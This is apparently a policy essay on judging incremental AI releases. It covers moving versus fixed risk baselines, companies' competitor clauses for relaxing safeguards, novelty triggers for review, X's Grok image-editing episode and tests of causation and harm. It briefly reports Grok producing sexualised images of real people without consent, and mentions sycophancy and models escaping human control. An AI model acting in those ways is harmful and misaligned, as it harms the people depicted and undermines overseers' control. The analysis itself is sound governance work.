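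For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that a model brings about a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The later date makes sense because the concern is that AI research will accelerate, and OpenAI needs a recent normal speed to measure that against.

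With a baseline fixed at a past date, a developer can't make a model look safer by pointing to other recent models. But once every leading model greatly outperforms the tools of 2021, a comparison with those tools gives the same result for all of them and can't show which update increased the risk. Defences also change, and the same help from a model would lead to fewer attacks if laboratories that sell synthetic DNA screened orders more strictly than in 2021. A fixed baseline shows how much risk AI has added altogether, while the previous release is a better baseline for judging one update, so a developer has good reason to report both comparisons.

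*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to compare a model with appropriate base cases when deciding whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial. It also recommends a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. The margin is especially important with a moving baseline, because an underestimate of one model's risk carries over into the next comparison.

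### From 1% to 3% in twenty releases

An invented example shows how much a moving baseline can allow. Suppose the chance of a certain catastrophe is 1% a year. A rule permits any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the best model already available, and every release adds exactly that much. After n releases,

yearly risk = 1% + n × 0.1 percentage points

After five releases the annual risk is 1.5%, after ten it is 2%, and after twenty it is 3%. Every release has complied with the rule, and the twentieth passes as easily as the first. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 26% at an annual risk of 3%, compared with just under 10% at 1%.

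Suppose instead that the risk has a fixed cap of 1.5%. The first five releases pass. The sixth would raise the risk to 1.6%, so it has to wait until its developer or somebody else finds a way to reduce the risk.

A marginal rule with a fixed baseline gives the same result. If no release may bring the total increase since the start above 0.5 points, the sixth release still fails. As with Model B's updates, the problem comes from letting the baseline move.

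A moving baseline also gives developers a reason to split up their releases. A developer whose new model would add 0.3 points of risk could release it in three stages and pass each time. Competition makes the risk rise faster. If four companies each make five releases a year, and each release adds 0.1 points over the best model on the market, the risk goes from 1% to 3% in a single year.

The fixed cap stops the developer of the sixth release for adding 0.1 points, even though each of the first five developers added the same amount. And if a rival in another country ignores the cap and releases an equivalent model, the risk rises to 1.6% anyway. Several AI companies have written clauses into their safety policies to cover this second situation.

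### Clauses about competitors

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The most explicit clauses allow a developer to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

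Anthropic's September 2023 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to reduce it.

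That clause was still in version 2.2 (May 2025), but version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026. Marginal risk can still be part of Anthropic's case for a release.

OpenAI had no such clause until April 2025, when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. Under the clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this and conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

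OpenAI's clause outlasted Anthropic's, but it may change or disappear in the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that the company announced in August 2026.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line from version 3.0 of the protocols, in September 2025, but kept a narrower provision about securing model weights against theft. The company may adjust the recommended security level if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

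The other three companies' frameworks, all from February 2025, do not explicitly permit relaxing safeguards. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools. Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is a stricter test and depends on what counts as a new kind of harm.

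OpenAI's framework therefore uses both types of baseline. OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools of 2021, but may decide how much protection the model needs by looking at a competitor's latest release. That release could lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards than it otherwise would, even for a model well over the High threshold.

The condition that OpenAI remain "more protective" than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets no minimum. If the rival had no safeguards, a very weak filter would meet the condition. A third company could then point to OpenAI's reduced safeguards as a reason to lower its own. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is a stronger protection, if OpenAI can tell whether it has been met.

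### What a company would have to verify

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish three things about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues examine each one and note that the companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would establish them.

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival's model must first show that the rival's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold. Developers find this difficult even with their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a higher level of protection without having determined whether the model needed it. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

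The company must then show that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider may be unable to detect them by using the model. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards, so a fair comparison with a rival's is unlikely. Bias and commercial pressure could further distort the comparison by making a company too ready to believe that its own safeguards are better.

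Both steps are easier if the rival has published its weights, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model and try to remove its safeguards. Williams and colleagues say the EU code of practice appears to allow comparison with open models for security measures. They find it less clear whether the code allows this for safety measures, such as filters against misuse.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, and which safeguards it could reduce and by how much without causing one. Both decisions depend on the kind of harm.

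For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which the total would stay level, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

- **Awareness.** Malicious users know about the rival's less protected model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because a would-be attacker may know only the famous products, or may not realise that any model can help.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to that model easily. This is also questionable, especially if the alternative is an open model that needs expensive hardware and technical skill.
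- **No complementarities.** They gain nothing from using both models together. This is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination.

Suppose 100 people want to use AI for a serious cyberattack, and a company's rival has released an open model that would help them. If only 30 of them know about the model and can run it, the safeguards on the company's popular chatbot still block the other 70. If the company removed those safeguards because "the capability is already out there", the number of would-be attackers with access to the capability would more than triple, from 30 to 100.

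Accidents are different because they don't depend on anybody looking for a dangerous model. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is usually using the product they already have. Suppose a company has 50 million users, and its safeguards limit seriously harmful health advice to one case per million users a month. If it relaxes them to match a rival whose rate is four per million, its users will suffer 200 cases a month instead of 50, while the rival's users will suffer as many as before. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that worsen a mental illness or assist a suicide attempt, two of the examples Williams and colleagues give.

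They think total risk is even less likely to stay level for loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second one roughly doubles the chance, and escaped models might also interact. The argument behind the competitor clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed people who can use any model they like, but the frameworks apply it more widely. OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where much of the risk would come from the company's own model.

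### Does restraint by one company achieve anything?

A serious argument supports these clauses. If terrorists can already download a model that helps them build a weapon, a second company's strict filter may prevent very few attacks. The filter still slows the company down and sometimes refuses legitimate requests from biologists or security engineers, who may then take their work to the less careful rival. If enough customers leave, the careful company loses income and influence, and more people end up using the worse-protected model. Google DeepMind makes a related point in its framework, describing some measures as effective only if the whole industry adopts them.

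That is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker one for a company to drop its safeguards while there are none, because if every company waits for the others, nobody's safeguards survive. Anthropic's old clause dealt with this better than most by linking any relaxation to a public case for government action. A company that keeps its safeguards also gives regulators evidence that stricter protection is technically and commercially possible. Williams and colleagues add that safety can be a market advantage, since a good record may attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation. Restraint is also possible in practice. OpenAI reports holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow its releases.

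Critics of marginal risk object to the whole concept, not only the competitor clauses, because they see it as an excuse for conduct that people would condemn in any other dangerous industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but under a principle known by the French initials GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The AI clauses instead use the least protected model available as the baseline.

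Arithmetic supports part of the criticism. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe is as bad as several. The tenth developer adds about 0.9 percentage points to the total risk. If each developer instead has an 80% chance, the first nine make catastrophe almost certain, so the tenth adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point. The marginal test therefore makes the tenth developer look far safer in the second case, even though it is eighty times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk can be smallest when total risk is highest. Courts face the same pattern when several causes are each enough to produce a harm.

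Defenders of the concept can answer that this is a misuse of it. A comparison measures how much difference a decision makes, and somebody still has to judge whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable. Without the comparison, a regulator facing a high total risk might restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones because they belong to the same industry. People also accept this reasoning in some cases outside AI. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity experts may consider the added risk relatively small when another laboratory begins work on a virus that several already study, whereas work on a new pathogen would introduce new risks. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike most AI developers. Each laboratory also adds its own chance of a leak, so the added risk is small only if the laboratory is well run.

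The hardest objection to answer is that small increases in risk add up, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem. Several companies each weaken their safeguards slightly, every decision looks reasonable by itself, and no one notices how far the total risk has risen. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards at about the same time. The gradual version may provoke less public reaction, so it could go on for longer.

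Some AI developers share this worry. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". Z.AI, which releases open-weight models itself, accepts in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases can compound across successive releases even when each looks acceptable. The framework recommends that developers periodically check whether accumulated gains in capability call for a different release threshold.

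Honest and accurate assessments would not remove the problem. In the example where risk rose from 1% to 3%, every developer measured its contribution correctly and stayed within the limit. A developer can know its own marginal risk and still not know the total risk, which also depends on what other developers have released.

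## Should only new kinds of harm count?

Small increases in risk are hard to track, so a simpler rule might be to review a release only when it makes a new harm possible. An update that only made an existing harm more common would then need no review. Whether this rule is sensible depends on what "new" means, and the word has at least five possible meanings here.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
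| The kind of harm | A model designs a pathogen unlike any known one |
| Its scale | A gang that telephoned 50 fraud victims a day now telephones 50,000 |
| Its cost | A convincing forged video that cost $5,000 now costs 50 cents |
| Who can cause it | A teenager who can't program breaks into a company's network |
| Who is exposed to it | A scam that worked only in English reaches speakers of Icelandic |

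Several of these often change together, since a harm that becomes cheaper to cause usually becomes more common. But they can also change separately. For example, the same gang could start calling people in Iceland without making more calls or spending less on each one.

### How existing rules define novelty

OpenAI uses novelty to decide which dangers to test for. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it tracks an area of capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A severe harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A harm is net new if people can't cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, but could with frontier AI. A harm also qualifies if it was already possible, but not at that scale, at that cost or for that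 threat actor. The criterion therefore covers every sense in the table except who is exposed.

The parenthesis makes the criterion easy to meet, because almost any harm is new if it is described specifically enough. Fraud is old, for example, but nobody in 2021 could have defrauded a million people in a day for $100. The requirement that a harm be severe probably keeps more harms off the list. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, it cited its definition of severe harm rather than claiming that AI persuasion wasn't new.

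OpenAI uses the "net new" criterion to decide which areas of capability to track, not which updates to review. Once it tracks cybersecurity, it tests every release its framework covers for hacking ability, whether or not that release makes anything new possible.

OpenAI also uses novelty to separate its two capability levels. A High model's capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A Critical model's capabilities pose a meaningful risk of creating "a qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm that has no close parallel in the past. For example, a model is High if it helps novices make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Significantly increasing an existing risk is therefore enough to require safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

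The detailed thresholds don't follow this division exactly. A model also reaches Critical if, with the right equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help, even if governments already regulate that threat. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and developing working attacks on them by itself. Skilled people already do this to individual systems, so the novelty is mainly in the scale and in a model doing the work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that Astra might have reached this level, warned of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale".

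Meta used to have a stricter test. Its *Frontier AI Framework* set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a particular route to a catastrophe. Read literally, this excluded a model that made an attack ten times easier if a determined attacker could have carried out the attack without it.

Meta has since abandoned most of that test. Under version 2, renamed Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only one of the two ways to reach the Critical level, and applies only to risks that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment. The change seems to date from early 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under an updated safety framework.

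Version 2 has a "net new" criterion almost identical to OpenAI's, and one of Meta's threat scenarios shows that it covers more than new kinds of harm. The scenario involves "pig butchering", a fraud in which the scammer spends weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. Criminals already do this on a large scale. Meta includes it because AI could automate the work, from choosing victims to moving the money, so that the scams take much less time or money.

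### Colorado's test and its repeal

Colorado came closer than either company to requiring a review when an individual update created a new risk. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a deliberate change to an AI system as a substantial modification if it resulted in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. A company that used a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, would have had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days after the modified version became available, so the new version could have been used on applicants for three months before the assessment was finished.

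Suppose a hiring tool already puts older applicants at a slight disadvantage. One update triples that disadvantage. Another leaves it unchanged but slightly disadvantages people with disabilities, whom the tool had treated fairly. The second update creates a new risk because it exposes a new group. A company could argue that the first update creates no new risk because it only increases an existing one, even though the first update may do far more harm.

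Industry groups wanted different wording. In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested covering only a change that "materially increases the known risk" of discrimination (*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, 2024). BSA (2024), a software trade association, preferred to cover a change to the system's core capabilities that materially increases reasonably foreseeable risks. For the tool that treats older applicants worse, both proposals are arguably better than the original wording, because they count a large increase in an old risk. But covering only known risks rewards companies for not looking for them, since a company that had never tested its tool for disability bias could say it knew of no such risk.

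None of these tests will apply, because Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Under the act's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), a modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system is for, as shown by its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Developers must also notify the companies using their systems of any "material update", which includes any update likely to materially affect relevant outputs or performance. Both updates to the hiring tool could require a notice, whether or not the risk was new.

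The new law requires less after that notice. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

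### The argument for reviewing only new harms

The argument for a novelty rule is that reviewers should spend their time on harms that nobody has dealt with before. It has three premises: qualified reviewers are scarce; familiar harms already have remedies, such as criminal law, content filters and complaint procedures; and studying a hazard again for the next release teaches reviewers little.

The first premise is true, at least for the most demanding reviews. A laboratory study of biological risk takes specialists months of work, while developers may update their models hundreds of times a year.

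Reviewers with limited time have to set priorities, but novelty is only one possible priority. Suppose they can review only one of two updates. The first would raise the number of people a known scam defrauds each year from 10,000 to 15,000. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a new fraud with 100,000 victims. The first update adds 5,000 expected victims and the second adds 100, but reviewers who counted only new kinds of harm would choose the second.

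A supporter of the rule could reply that nobody can estimate a new harm that precisely. The true chance might be one in ten, or there might be millions of victims. This uncertainty is a good reason to give new harms extra weight, especially if they could be catastrophic, but it doesn't justify ignoring a large and well-documented increase in an old harm.

The second premise, about remedies, has some support because people often learn to deal with a harm by seeing it happen. Banks know what ordinary fraud looks like because they have seen so much of it. OpenAI notes that past deployments provide important information about existing risks, but that a net-new risk may need significant safeguards before it has ever caused harm. Waiting to learn from the first occurrence is unacceptable if it could kill thousands of people.

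However, a remedy that works when a harm is rare can fail when the same kind of harm becomes common. Suppose a website receives 200 complaints a day about abusive pictures and its moderators can handle 1,000, so they remove each picture the same day. If a new tool raises the number of complaints to 5,000 a day, the backlog grows by 4,000 a day and reaches 40,000 after ten days. The law is the same and the moderators are as good as before, but most victims now wait a week or more while other people copy their pictures.

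Remedies also work less well when many people can cause the harm. Police can more easily investigate a few forgers who need special equipment than a million people who each make one forgery at home. And some remedies inevitably come too late, such as the damages a court might award over an intimate picture that strangers have already seen.

Whether a developer should track persuasion can depend on confidence in other remedies. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would handle the rest through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune reported that these measures included restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion needs a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The framework's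 first version had set its Critical threshold for persuasion at content that could make almost anyone act on a belief that ran against their own interest. A ban on campaign use would be a weak defence against such content.

OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework has a separate heading for harmful manipulation. A company can therefore leave a harm out of one framework and still have to address it under another.

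The third premise, that repeated review adds little, is correct when nothing relevant has changed. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little additional safeguard testing. Meta presumes that a model with minor fine-tuning or tool changes has the same risk level as the original, and doesn't require a new report for it. Without some such rule, developers would repeat expensive studies even when they already knew the results.

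But for an incremental release, a reviewer often can't tell whether anything relevant has changed without repeating at least part of the old review. If further training has weakened a model's refusal to help with a familiar crime, the developer will find out by testing for that crime again. The old review may also have underestimated the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats any single measurement of these abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. Even Meta limits its presumption. It promises a new report if significant changes, such as code execution tools or new kinds of input or output, materially increase dangerous capabilities, and an updated report if a model moves from closed access to an open release.

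The three premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than a novelty rule. Reviewers can skip work that would only confirm an earlier result, and should take particular care with harms nobody has experienced. They still need a way to notice when a familiar harm is about to become much easier to cause or more common.

### Grok's image editing on X

The social network X provided a clear case in late December 2025, when it introduced a function that let people edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could tell Grok how to change a picture somebody else had posted, without needing the consent of the person in it. When users made their requests in replies, Grok posted the results publicly, where the person's friends and followers could see them. Many users asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothes.

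Three estimates of how many sexualised pictures Grok produced used different methods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. It used AI to help identify the sexualised ones, then applied their share to the total. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in those 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

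The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women over nine days. Its journalists used AI models to classify several hundred thousand of Grok's pictures and checked a selection by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined a 24-hour period in early January and found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed pictures an hour, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading websites for such material.

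The first two totals differ partly because the campaign group covered a longer period and didn't count only women. Its definition also included people in swimwear. Because it examined the finished pictures and not the requests, its total may include invented people and users who edited photos of themselves. The number of victims is therefore uncertain. But if only one in ten pictures in the newspaper's lower estimate showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would still be 180,000 pictures in nine days.

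This was not a new kind of harm, since Kapoor and colleagues had already examined fake sexual pictures in 2024. A rule limited to new kinds of harm would therefore not have covered the function. But much was new in the other four senses. The function was free for many users and needed only a one-sentence instruction. It put the ability in front of everyone who used X, including people who would never have looked for a specialised website. It put anyone who had posted an ordinary photograph at risk, and it produced an enormous number of pictures.

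The "net new" criterion refers to scale, cost and actor, so it could have covered all this except the change in who was exposed. But OpenAI and Meta also require the harm to be catastrophic, which for OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or enormous economic damage. Fake intimate pictures would probably not meet that threshold, however many there were, so a framework like theirs would leave the problem to other company policies.

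X's first change, on January 9, allowed only paying subscribers to edit pictures by replying to Grok. Fewer people could then cause the harm this way, and they had to pay to do it, but free users could still edit pictures in other ways. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. Reuters reporters later tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised versions in response to most of their requests, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

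Foreseeing the problem did not require a new theory of harm. In a few minutes, a tester could have uploaded a photograph of a clothed colleague, with the colleague's permission, and asked Grok to undress them.

### The duty to assess a function before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a review when a new function is likely to affect risk significantly, a trigger that fits this case better than novelty does. Under Article 34, very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the systemic risks of their services once a year and also before launching functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children.

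A function can have a critical impact by creating a new risk or by making an old one much worse. The assessment must come before launch, unlike the one in Colorado's repealed act. Because the duty applies to functions of the service, it can cover a new button even if the model behind it has not changed. The EU AI Act's tests for modified models could easily miss such a change.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X to determine whether it had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether it had sent the Commission a report on Grok's functions before launching them. Opening proceedings does not establish that X broke the law. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

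The Act doesn't define "critical impact", so the platform is the first to judge whether its own function would have one, and it may have commercial reasons to launch quickly. The duty also applies only to very large platforms and search engines, not to AI developers generally. A small website that offered the same editing function wouldn't have to do the assessment, even though it could harm the same people.

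### Which kinds of novelty could trigger a review

A new kind of harm is a poor trigger for review by itself. Someone must already have thought of the harm and looked for it to know that an update has made it possible, and that is much of the work of a review. The GPT-4o update, for example, was released without a test for sycophancy. New kinds of harm are better used to decide what reviewers should test for. When someone discovers one, developers can add a test and keep applying it to later releases, even though the harm is no longer new.

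Scale is hard to use directly because the number of harmful acts is known only after launch. But a developer knows roughly how many people will be able to use a function, how many requests each may make and whether the results will be public, all of which affect that number. A rule could require a review when the expected number of users rises tenfold, as it does in the invented release A.3.

A drop in the time, money or skill needed to cause harm is a better trigger for review than a new kind of harm, because a developer can measure it before launch. The developer can ask someone with no training to attempt a harmful task with the last reviewed version and with the new one, then record the time, money and number of steps each attempt takes. If a forgery that took two hours now takes one minute, that is a reason for review whether or not forgery is a new kind of harm. The developer should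 compare each new version with the last one reviewed. Otherwise, five updates that each cut the time by 40% could cut it by 92% in total without any single update seeming large enough to review.

The developer can often judge exposure from the function's design, by asking whether the update lets users act on people who have not chosen to take part, such as by altering their pictures, imitating their voices or ranking their job applications. Grok's editing function clearly did, but so do many harmless functions, such as one that removes strangers from the background of a holiday photograph. This trigger should therefore lead first to a short test for obvious abuse, and to a full review only if the function fails that test.

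## Did this release cause the harm?

Reviewers assess an update before anyone knows what it will do. After an injury, a court or an investigator works backwards from the harm to its causes. With an incremental release, they have to decide whether the AI system caused the harm and whether the latest change did. If Model A would have given the same dangerous advice that A.1 gave, the system may have caused the injury, but the extra training made no difference.

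### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a user gets an answer from A.1 that two medicines are safe to combine, and the combination makes her ill. If she would have received a warning from Model A and followed it, the release of A.1 is a but-for cause of her illness. This compares releasing A.1 with keeping Model A in service, which is usually a more realistic alternative than having no chatbot.

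The but-for test works badly when the same harm could come about in more than one way. One such case is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose an attacker asks both A.1 and a competitor's model for a program that will break into a hospital's server. Both models write one, and he runs the two programs at the same moment. Either program would have got him in without the other, so by the but-for test neither caused the break-in, which is absurd.

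Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one cause does the harm before another that was ready to take over has any effect. Suppose the attacker asks only A.1 and breaks in with its program. If A.1 had refused, he would have used the competitor's model to break in instead. The but-for test therefore does not count A.1's program as a cause, even though the attacker used it to break in. A developer could argue on this basis that its model did not cause the harm whenever a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks rely on similar reasoning before a release.

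Lawyers can sometimes make the test work by describing the harm more precisely. If the attacker would have needed an hour longer with the competitor's model, then the two o'clock break-in would not have happened without A.1. But on that description, anything that changed the timing is a cause, including the traffic that made the attacker late getting home.

### Three tests for harms with several causes

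The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause of a harm if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

When the attacker runs both programs, one such set contains A.1's program, his decision to run it and an unrepaired flaw in the server. Without the program, the other two conditions would not have produced a break-in, so A.1's program is a cause. The competitor's program is also a cause, because it belongs to a similar set. When the competitor's model is only a backup, A.1's program is still a cause, but the competitor's model is not, because the attacker never ran a program from it.

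The NESS test is harder to apply to people than to servers. An engineer can list conditions that are certain to let an intruder into a server, but nobody can do that for a person believing a false diagnosis or acting on bad advice.

California's courts use the substantial-factor test. The state's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. A jury could easily find that both programs were substantial factors when the attacker ran them together. The backup case is less certain, because an optional sentence in the instructions restores the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Each jury must also decide largely for itself what counts as "substantial". The American Law Institute, whose summaries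 of the law influence many American courts, has abandoned the substantial-factor test as confusing.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an actual cause mathematically. They describe a situation with variables, and with equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The version in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) has three conditions, which in simplified form are:

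1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. If some other facts are held as they really were, changing the event would have prevented the harm.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

In the backup case, let A be 1 if the attacker gets a program from A.1 and 0 if he doesn't. Let R be the same for the rival's model, and let H be 1 if he breaks in. He turns to the rival only if A.1 refuses, and either program is enough, so the equations are:

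R = 1 − A

H = 1 if A = 1 or R = 1, and otherwise 0

The actual values are A = 1, R = 0 and H = 1. If we change A to 0 and let everything else follow, R becomes 1 and H stays at 1, so A.1's program is not a cause of the break-in under the but-for test. The Halpern-Pearl definition allows us to hold R at its actual value of 0. Changing A to 0 then makes H equal 0, so A.1's program is a cause under that definition.

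When the attacker runs both programs, A and R are both 1 and neither depends on the other. Changing A while holding R at 1 would not prevent the break-in. Only changing both would, so the two programs together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. Two earlier versions of the definition are less strict and would count each program as a cause by itself.

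| Test | Is A.1's program a cause if the attacker runs both? | Is it a cause if the rival's model is only a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No |
| NESS | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial factor | Probably | Unclear |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 version | Part of a cause | Yes |

The agreement between NESS and Halpern-Pearl has a formal explanation. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) formalized the idea behind NESS and gave conditions under which the resulting definition matches the Halpern-Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples that he and Pearl had considered. In the 2015 paper, however, he concedes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best he can hope to show is that a definition is useful.

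Different tests are useful for different questions. Suppose the backup in the example is the developer's own Model A, which would have written the same program if A.1 had never come out. NESS and Halpern-Pearl still count A.1's program as a cause, which matters to a court deciding whether the developer should pay. An engineer deciding whether to withdraw A.1 needs the but-for answer, which is that going back to Model A would not have stopped the attack.

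### Harm compared with what outcome?

An action can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. A surgeon who removes an appendix causes a scar, but the patient would have been worse off without the operation. A theory of harm therefore has to compare what happened with some other outcome, and whether the action counts as harm depends on which outcome the theory uses.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, choose a default action and ask what would have happened if the agent had taken it. In a simple case with only one possible outcome for each action,

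harm = the larger of 0 and (value of the default outcome − value of the actual outcome)

If the actual outcome is better than the default, the harm is zero. If the default action could have led to several outcomes, the harm is the average over those outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from the Halpern-Pearl approach to causation. An event harms a person only if it caused an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative outcome and leaves them below a default level of well-being. They acknowledge that the verdict "will depend very much on the choice of utility function and default value", where the utility function rates how good or bad each outcome is.

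Richens and colleagues answer with an example in which an officer can swim out to save a drowning soldier. One gunman will shoot the soldier if the officer rescues him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second gunman shoots the soldier. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. A definition based on actual causation can instead compare this outcome with a rescue in which the first gunman still doesn't fire. The soldier would have survived that rescue, so under that definition the officer harmed him.

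In Richens and colleagues' second example, Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but doesn't. They say that she has failed to benefit him, not harmed him, and that a definition of harm that requires considering every action open to her can lead to the wrong conclusion. Their own answer depends on treating "no gift" as the default. If Alice had promised Bob the clubs and he had sold his old ones, many people would choose a different default and decide that she had harmed him.

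Disputes about AI releases often depend on the same choice of what to compare the release with. Suppose a man with an infection follows A.1's advice to wait two days before seeing a doctor, and he takes six weeks to recover. On Model A's advice, he would have seen a doctor that day and recovered in two weeks, so compared with Model A, the release lengthened his illness by four weeks. With no chatbot, he would have ignored the symptoms and been ill for twelve weeks, so by that comparison the release shortened his illness by six weeks. If the default is a competent nurse on a telephone helpline, whose advice would have had him well in one week, the release lengthened his illness by five weeks.

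Comparing the update with Model A isolates the update's effect, but it is a poor measure of what the developer owes the man, because Model A may have been dangerous too. Product law often uses a standard that depends on neither version, such as the safety users are entitled to expect.

### From 4 to 6 cases per million

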